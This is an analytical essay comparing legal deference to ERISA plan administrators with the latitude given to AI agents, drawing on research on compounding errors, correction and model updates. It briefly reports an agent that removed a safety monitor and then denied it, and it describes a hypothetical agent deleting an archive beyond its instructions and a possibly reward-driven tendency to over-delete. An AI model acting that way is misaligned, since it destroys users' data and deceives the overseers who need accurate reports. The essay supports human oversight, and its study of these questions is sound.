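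Copies of a language model raise the same problem. Suppose 20 copies read much the same instruction and 18 get it right. Statisticians correct for this overlap by dividing the number of readings, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two results. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 20 readings count as about 1.9 independent ones, and if *ρ* is 1, they count as one. With *ρ* at 0.5, one new, independent error would lower the estimated accuracy from 90 percent to roughly 59 percent, compared with 86 percent if the 20 readings had been independent.

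### Errors that stay in the conversation

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts by assuming that a model's errors are independent. Under that assumption, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* gets through *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 percent per step, that is about 37 percent for 100 steps. The paper then tests whether *p* stays the same after the model has made mistakes.

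Each model received a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, it was given a word, looked up the word's number and added that number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong.

The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but their size did not prevent this drop.

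The effect disappeared in the "thinking" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These versions stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training which rewards success on the task may weaken a model's tendency to continue patterns in the text.

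Thinking helps less when the model is still working on the problem it got wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percent lower than when the models saw no earlier attempt. On one set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52 percent to 17.5 percent after seeing one wrong attempt. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not eliminate the drop. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new solutions were structurally similar to the failed one.

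The stronger models in that experiment did much better. On the same problems, GPT-5 fell from 88.8 percent to 88.1, and Gemini 3 Pro did not drop when shown one wrong attempt. On another set, GPT-5 fell from 91 percent to 85. These sets contained only 10 and 21 problems, so a gap of a few points means little. The failed attempts came from a few open models, not from whichever model was being tested, so a model can be misled by an error it did not write.

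### A bad sign or a cause of failure?

A model that has just made an error may fail later because the error is still in the text it is working from, or because the task was already hard. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations for Qwen3-8B, a small model that did chores in a simulated household by typing commands. It completed 40.1 percent of the tasks in which it made no invalid moves, and 6.7 percent of those in which failed commands and their error messages filled at least 40 percent of the record.

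The researchers then stopped the model a quarter of the way or halfway through a task and inserted one to three failed commands that left the household unchanged. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length at the same point. One failed command lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text also lowered the success rate, and the failed commands lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more.

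So most of the original 33-point gap probably came from hard tasks, which produce both errors and failures. The error is therefore a poor explanation of later failure, but it can still be a good predictor of it. The full gap is relevant to deciding whether to rely on the model for the rest of the task, while the smaller, experimental figure is relevant to deciding whether to delete the error from the record. A larger model, GPT-5.1, showed a similar gap in the same household, succeeding in 80.5 percent of runs without an error and 33.3 percent of runs with one. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the insertion test on that model.

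Many errors do no lasting damage. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors made by AI agents, models that can take actions such as clicking and typing as well as write, while using websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 percent. The gap was still about 20 percentage points when the researchers compared only tasks on which both models had made errors.

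Duan and colleagues also looked at agents that recovered from one error and then made another. The agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type, slightly below the rate for all errors. Some types may be easier to fix, so the agents had not necessarily learned anything. Still, the result gives little reason to generalize from one kind of mistake to another. Roberts similarly limited his remark about repeated errors to readings of the same plan provision.

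### Wrong guesses about an unfinished instruction

Adding numbers and carrying out chores are not much like interpretation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiments to a misread instruction in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that a model could do from one complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal the details one message at a time. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, which suggests three hours. The user's last message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three" has to give up a reading that was sensible at the time.

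Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the models received the complete instruction. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, propose full solutions too early, and still build on those solutions after the user had supplied the missing facts. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The models could still do the tasks, since their best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

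Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that this is a breakdown between user and model, not a defect in the model's abilities. They have a point, because the user in these tests withholds facts that the model needs. Wording can matter too. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some systems that answer questions from retrieved documents lose much of their accuracy when someone breaks the question into clues, even if all the clues arrive in one message. In the 2025 experiment, though, models given all the pieces at once scored about 95 percent as well as they did on the original instruction, so wording accounts for little of the drop in that experiment.

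Newer models handle late information better. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested models including GPT 5.5 on conversations in which the user revealed a missing detail, revised an earlier one or switched to a related task. Each conversation ended with a request with a known correct answer. The table gives GPT 5.5's scores when each kind of change happened twice.

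| Changes during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one complete instruction | 99.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Missing details revealed | 96.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Earlier details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 82.0% |
| All three kinds | 80.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% |

In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1's score on school math problems fell from 91.7 percent to 70.7 percent when the details arrived gradually. GPT 5.5 lost only three points on problems from the same collection. The older test split each problem into more pieces, but the improvement is probably real, because Laban and colleagues found that even two pieces were enough to cause trouble for GPT-4o.

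Switching tasks remains difficult, perhaps because the model has to ignore more of the earlier conversation. Restating the user's whole current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's post-switch score on database queries from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored with a single instruction. Old material can evidently interfere even when the model is given the right request.

However, a user who revises a detail has changed the instruction, and the model may have read the original correctly. Tack and colleagues' results show that a recent model can usually follow such a change, but not how often it would notice its own misreading without being told.

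### What models do with a correction

Xerox's administrator proposed his second reading after a court had explained what was wrong with the first. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models similar help under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, a second model explained the mistake without giving the answer away. The second model had the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

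Corrections helped, especially detailed ones. On a difficult mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick's final score was 26.7 percentage points higher with full explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The models then leveled off below the score they would have reached by taking in all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to one or two wrong options, even though trying the others would have led them to the right one.

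Jiang and colleagues then sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds, with and without extended thinking. Depending on the task, they attributed between 62.8 and 100 percent of these errors to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The percentages exclude mistakes the model corrected. The researchers also tested whether the model's confidence, the length of the problem or the familiarity of the subject explained the resistance to feedback, and found that none of them did.

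The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may use corrections better. But *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on coding agents, found that agents may still repeat behavior a user has already corrected. Its method turned each correction into a lasting rule with a defined scope and checked the agent's actions against the rule where a reliable check was possible. This substantially reduced violations, mostly in tests with simulated users. The method also depends on the system correctly interpreting how broadly the user meant the correction to apply.

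Some assistants save notes from one conversation to use in the next, so a mistake in the notes can affect later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied assistants that had wrongly accepted a user's claim and sometimes wrote it into their notes. In one system, two turns spent editing the notes cut failures in later chats from 35.3 percent to 29.9. Taking the claim back in conversation lowered failures on related topics only from 36.3 percent to 33.6, so a user who just says "forget that" may leave much of the problem in place.

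### The same error in every copy

Starting a new conversation with no saved notes removes the old error from the model's context, but it also restores the conditions that produced the error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a command that has just failed. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of this effect, because it gave the model new information without the old command to copy. Deleting the command and letting the model try again worked less well, because a model that always chooses its most likely output will produce the same command from the same text.

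In practice, copies of a model do not always agree, because developers usually let models choose their words with some randomness. Laban and colleagues set the randomness to its lowest level and ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same tasks. Its good and bad runs differed by about 3 points on average when it received a complete instruction, and by around 30 when the instruction arrived in pieces. A second copy's answer to a complete instruction would therefore have added almost nothing to the first. In a long conversation, copies can diverge widely, so one copy's failure is a less certain guide to another's.

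If each copy misreads an instruction 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer of three copies is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If all three copies always make the same mistake, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, which is no better than a single copy. Experiments have found results closer to each of these extremes. Voting barely helped one of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested on running totals, but voting across separate attempts steadily improved GPT-OSS-20B's answers in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. The same model got worse when it kept revising its own drafts.

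Different models provide more independent evidence than copies of the same model do, but their errors are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or underlying design, and when both were more accurate overall. As models improve, a second model's opinion may therefore become more reliable but less independent.

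Other evidence shows more variety among models. Jiang and colleagues found little overlap in the questions on which different models resisted correction. Duan and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on tasks where at least one of them recovered from all its errors. Only one model did so in 52.9 percent of those tasks, and all three did in 7.8 percent. These findings are compatible with correlated errors, because two models can choose the same wrong answer at first but differ in whether they later abandon it.

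Roberts valued having one administrator read the plan the same way for everyone. Copies of one model can offer that uniformity on a much larger scale, but they can also all misread the same instruction. After one such error, an observer should sharply raise the estimated chance that other copies will fail on that instruction, but change the estimate for unrelated instructions much less.

### Whether the record survives retraining

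When a developer retrains a model, its past errors become evidence about a predecessor, and the new version may no longer have the fault that caused them. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) worked on the difficulty that Laban and colleagues had identified. They took a model's own answers to instructions given in full and trained it to respond the same way when the information came in pieces. Small models from four families then reached between 92 and 100 percent of their single-instruction performance.

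Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an added reward for issuing commands that the simulated household could carry out. Its overall success rate was 41.2 percent, compared with 31.2 percent when training rewarded only finished tasks. Among runs that contained an error, the success rate rose from 21.0 to 52.4 percent. After the retraining, an error was therefore a much weaker sign of failure than before.

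Retraining does not always remove the fault, and it can create others. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it classified an earlier draft as wrong. Before this training, the model scored 52 percent on a set of competition problems from a clean start, but only 17.5 percent when given one wrong draft. Training raised the score with a wrong draft to 40.6 percent, but it also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

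An update can make an AI system misread instructions it used to read correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases "negative flips" and measures them as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old version read 900 of 1,000 instructions correctly, and the new one fixes 60 of the 100 failures but breaks 30 of the successes. Its overall score rises from 90 percent to 93, but it misreads one in thirty of the instructions the old version read correctly. No signal in the paper's tests reliably predicted which answers would flip.

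An old record is still useful after an update, because successive versions of a model usually have much in common, but it should count for less. If an observer gave half weight to a record of 18 good readings and 2 bad ones, it would count as 9 and 1. The estimated chance of a good reading would still be 90 percent, but it would fall to 82 percent if the new version misread its first instruction. With full weight, it would fall only to 86 percent. Testing the new version on the old instructions, including those its predecessor read correctly, would improve the estimate more than any adjustment to the weight.

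## Should an AI system keep its interpretive latitude after a bad call?

Suppose Dana, who manages a design office, asks an AI agent to "clean up old files", and it deletes an archive of finished projects. Dana restores the archive from a backup and tells the agent that the office needs it when clients dispute a bill. A week later she asks the agent to "tidy the shared folder". That could mean sorting the files, renaming them, moving old ones elsewhere or deleting duplicates, and she has to decide how much of the choice to leave to the agent.

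In *Conkright*, the Supreme Court applied ERISA to a person's reading of a pension plan, so the case does not settle whether an AI system should keep its latitude after a bad call. The comparison with a software agent is the writer's own. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between statutes and the written rules that developers give AI systems. It argues that legal systems have appeals and accepted methods for controlling disputed readings, while the usual ways of training AI systems have no comparable safeguards. It addresses disagreement among interpreters, not what to do with one that has already made a mistake.

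Dana has three main options. She can leave the agent its full interpretive latitude, meaning the freedom to act on any reasonable reading of "tidy." She can remove that latitude and approve every change herself. Or she can give the agent latitude within limits, much as the Texas court in *Rubion* thought a judge could do with a trustee. For example, the agent might sort and rename files as it likes but ask before deleting any.

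The agent's first reading was probably unreasonable. The files in an archive are old, but people keep archives to preserve them. Whether the second instruction raises the same issue is as debatable as it was in the Xerox case. The words and the folder are new, but the agent again has to decide whether an instruction to put files in order permits deleting them.

### The terms of the grant

Dana's instruction has no clause like the one that gave Xerox's administrator power to interpret the plan. Applied strictly, *Firestone* would therefore have given her agent no deference, even before it deleted the archive. That rule would make agents nearly useless, because short instructions always leave something out.

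Developers therefore give agents a general grant of discretion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in the gaps in an instruction while controlling side effects. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), required an agent to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covered which sub-goals it could pursue, what costs and side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. The scope also had to include a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

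A grant like this is much easier to adjust than a pension plan. Dana can withdraw permission to delete files in one folder this afternoon and restore it next week. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules. A separate check runs before the dot acts.

The two cases also differ in who wants to end the discretion. Xerox wanted its administrator to keep the discretion it had given him, and the lower courts overrode that choice. Dana gave the agent its latitude and now wants to take it back, so an argument for respecting the grantor's choice gives the agent no claim against her. The argument would be stronger against a developer who took latitude away from every customer's agent because one customer had lost an archive, since some of the others might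 accept the risk.

This is complicated by Dana's colleagues, who also keep work in the shared folder and never agreed to let an agent decide what to delete. Like the Xerox employees, they bear the consequences of an interpretation that somebody else authorized.

### The cost of checking

Roberts expected deference to save judges work. Dana can save more work than a judge could, because an agent can show her its plan before it changes any files, so she can reject a bad reading before it does harm.

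Checking still takes time, and invented figures can help show when it is worthwhile. Suppose tidying the folder involves 200 changes, including 12 deletions, and Dana needs 15 seconds to check each change. If the agent misreads the instruction and deletes files the office needs, she spends six hours replacing them. If it only misfiles them, she spends 20 minutes moving them back. Before the archive error, the agent had read nine instructions well and one badly, so the error raises its estimated chance of a bad reading from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

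| Expected cost to Dana, in minutes | Full latitude | No latitude | Approval for deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the archive error | 36 | 50 | 5 |
| After the archive error | 65 | 50 | 7 |
| After the error, if Dana sometimes approves bad deletions | 65 | 83 | 13 |

The error reverses the order of the first two columns. Before it, approving everything costs more than trusting the agent, and afterward it costs less, so a single mistake could justify ending full latitude if those were Dana's only options. But approving only the deletions costs far less than either in both cases. With these figures, full latitude is the best policy only if the chance of a bad reading is below about 0.9 percent.

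The last row assumes that Dana misses half of the bad deletions when she looks through 200 changes, but only a tenth when she looks through 12. Approving everything then becomes the most expensive policy. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave a similar reason for avoiding too many confirmations, warning that people asked to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming all of them.

Limits work only if Dana can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. Moving a file can break every document that links to it, even though the move looks harmless. The calculation also depends heavily on the backup. If she can recover any deleted file in five minutes, full latitude loses her less than a minute on average and is the best policy again, even after the error.

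### Predictability and uniformity

Roberts thought deference made a plan more predictable for the employer. Written rules may give an AI system's user less assurance. In a study by He et al., a panel of models applied the same rules to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations and often reached different judgments. The researchers then tried two methods modeled on legal practice. One rewrote the ambiguous rules, as an agency or legislature might. The other gave the models instructions for interpreting rules, much as canons guide judges. Both made the models' judgments more consistent.

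Dana could either replace "tidy" with "sort the files by client and delete only exact duplicates" or give the agent a canon, such as choosing the reading that is easiest to undo whenever an instruction is unclear. The canon would probably help her more, because it also covers instructions she hasn't thought of yet. Consistency alone would not be enough, since a panel of models could agree that "clean up" means "delete".

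No profession has a settled meaning for "tidy" the way actuaries have a settled practice on interest. Dana can predict what her agent will do mainly because she has watched it, and a model update may change the behavior she relies on.

Uniformity was Roberts's best policy argument for pensions, but it matters little to Dana, who has no reason to care whether a stranger's folder looks like hers. She would care if a colleague's agent, from another developer, kept undoing her agent's work, but a written office rule would solve this better than deferring to either agent. Uniformity matters more when software helps decide what many people are owed, as a lawsuit over health insurance claims illustrates.

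### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

In July 2023, customers of the health insurer Cigna sued over PxDx, a system the company used to review claims. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny payments "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time" when a treatment did not match preset criteria. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors used the system.

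Judge Dale Drozd, of the federal trial court for eastern California, disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In a passage that Courthouse News quoted, he described Cigna's reading as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion. Cigna's interpretation failed under the same lenient standard that Xerox's administrator had argued for.

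The ruling came early in the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether their claims can proceed. Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty continue, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported. But he dismissed every plaintiff's direct claim for benefits, and three of the six also lost their claims for equitable relief under ERISA. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had violated ERISA and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

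Drozd was reviewing a company's interpretation of its plan, so the case does not establish whether a court would defer to an AI system's interpretation. It does suggest that discretion granted to a particular person may not extend to the tools that person uses. The same problem arises if Dana's agent hands part of the folder to another agent. The 2025 Model Spec required every such sub-agent to work within the scope the user had approved.

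### Honest mistakes and flawed aims

Roberts's rule protects an honest mistake, so whoever applies it has to be able to recognize one. The deleted archive alone doesn't show whether Dana's agent made one. The agent might explain that it took "old" to mean "no longer needed", and the explanation might be accurate. But the developer might also have rewarded the agent for freeing up storage during training. In that case, it will tend to delete too much wherever it works, and correcting it about one archive will do little good.

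OpenAI has changed how it classifies such failures. In the 2025 Model Spec, an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" was an example of "misaligned goals". That category included simple misunderstandings and was separate from "execution errors". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 version groups both as failures originating with the model, and would have preferred to keep the distinction. The broader category suits a user like Dana, who usually cannot identify the cause and needs a backup in any case. But a developer deciding what to retrain needs to know whether the model misunderstood the request or pursued the wrong goal.

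An agent's own explanation may not settle the matter. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* worried that a model caught misbehaving could always produce some complicated justification, and that at least some of the developer's staff would believe it. Outright false statements are easier to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, recalls OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A false denial is a much better reason to withdraw latitude than a deleted archive, because it also undermines the reports a user would need to decide whether to trust the agent later.

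Developers can investigate an agent's aims more thoroughly than a court could investigate Becker's. They can give an instruction to thousands of copies working in test folders, changing the wording for some and the benefit of deleting files for others. If the copies delete more whenever deletion earns a reward, whatever the wording, misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the deletions.

Breyer's worry about a "free shot" also applies differently to AI agents. The risk of losing discretion may make an administrator careful, but taking away an agent's permission to delete files only limits the damage it can do. To make it more careful, the developer would have to use such errors in training.

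### How developers describe discretion and trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but says they can fail in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic also wants Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have flawed values without knowing it. Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for a person's approval is most likely to be worth the delay.

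Anthropic also aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. This resembles earned latitude, but it concerns the company's relationship with its models over time rather than one agent's record with one user. Dana can't use it to determine how many good decisions should be enough for her to stop checking deletions.

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models increasingly need good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the new rules on using earlier conversations and other context. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically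 but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. The limit on that agent's leeway depends on what a mistake would cost, not on whether the agent has made one before.

The same rules also affect how far Dana's correction extends. A model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user makes that clear. Dana's remark about the archive could therefore apply only to that archive, but it also suggests that the office keeps old work for a reason, and a sensible agent would consider that when working in the shared folder. She can remove the doubt by writing "never delete anything without asking me". Under the Spec, preferences that a model infers from context may not override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

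Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regretted that the company moved this guidance from a level nobody can override to one that users can. The change respects Dana's right to accept a risk to her own files but gives less protection to colleagues whose files are in the same folder. Mowshowitz welcomed a new section requiring models to support correction and shutdown, and noted a new rule against getting around restrictions by delegating the work.

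Microsoft released a 37-page draft code for its own models in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company has asked for comments. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. If Dana had locked some files, an agent that followed the code would leave the folder untidy rather than look for a way past the lock.

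These documents describe what developers want, and models do not always comply. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o followed the Model Spec in 72 percent of its tests and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Dana therefore has reason to block deletions through the folder's permissions as well as telling the agent not to delete anything.

### How people react when software errs

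People may be too quick to withdraw trust from software. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Participants who had seen the model forecast and err were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. They forgave similar mistakes more readily in a person.

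Those participants gave up a forecaster that was better than the alternative, but Dana doesn't know whether her agent tidies folders better than she does. A wrong forecast also destroys nothing, unlike a wrong deletion. Still, the experiments support Roberts's concern that one visible mistake can weigh too heavily. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A user who keeps control of deletions may likewise be more willing to leave the rest to an agent.

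Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) provides more recent data on people using Claude Code, its programming agent, at work. New users let it run without approving each action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action in advance, which suits programming because people can usually reverse a change. The figures do not show how users respond to a serious error, and anyone who gave up on the agent after losing an archive would not be among the experienced users.

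### The case for each policy

Full latitude makes most sense when an agent has a long record and its user can undo whatever it does. Dana has already borne the consequences of the first mistake, and the agent now has information about the archive that it lacked. If she stops using its judgment, she loses the benefit of that correction and the time the agent would have saved her. A user who reacts strongly to every error may also end up doing work that the agent does better.

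Dana has a stronger case for removing the agent's latitude completely if it lied about the deletion, because she can no longer rely on its account of what it plans to do. The case is also stronger if the agent deleted a second archive after she had corrected it, much as Liberty repeated its errors after Judge Bryant had explained them. Approving every change may also be worth the time while the developer looks for the cause, particularly if the folder holds other people's only copies. The extra work is easier to accept if the restriction is temporary.

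Under limits with leeway, Dana doesn't have to decide whether the mistake was honest, only which actions would be hard to reverse. Courts had no equally simple option with Section 9.6, because any method of calculating the offset would change what employees received, whereas a folder can be sorted without deleting anything. But Dana may overlook a dangerous action, and a restriction can stay in place long after the reason for it has gone.

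She could deal with the second problem by deciding in advance when to lift the restriction. For example, she could let the agent delete files without her approval once it has proposed 30 deletions in a row that she would have made herself. If one in ten of its proposals were still bad, it would have only about a 4 percent chance of passing, assuming the errors were independent. The deletions should come from different kinds of files, because 30 copies of the same logo would not test the agent much. She should also restart the count if the developer replaces the model.
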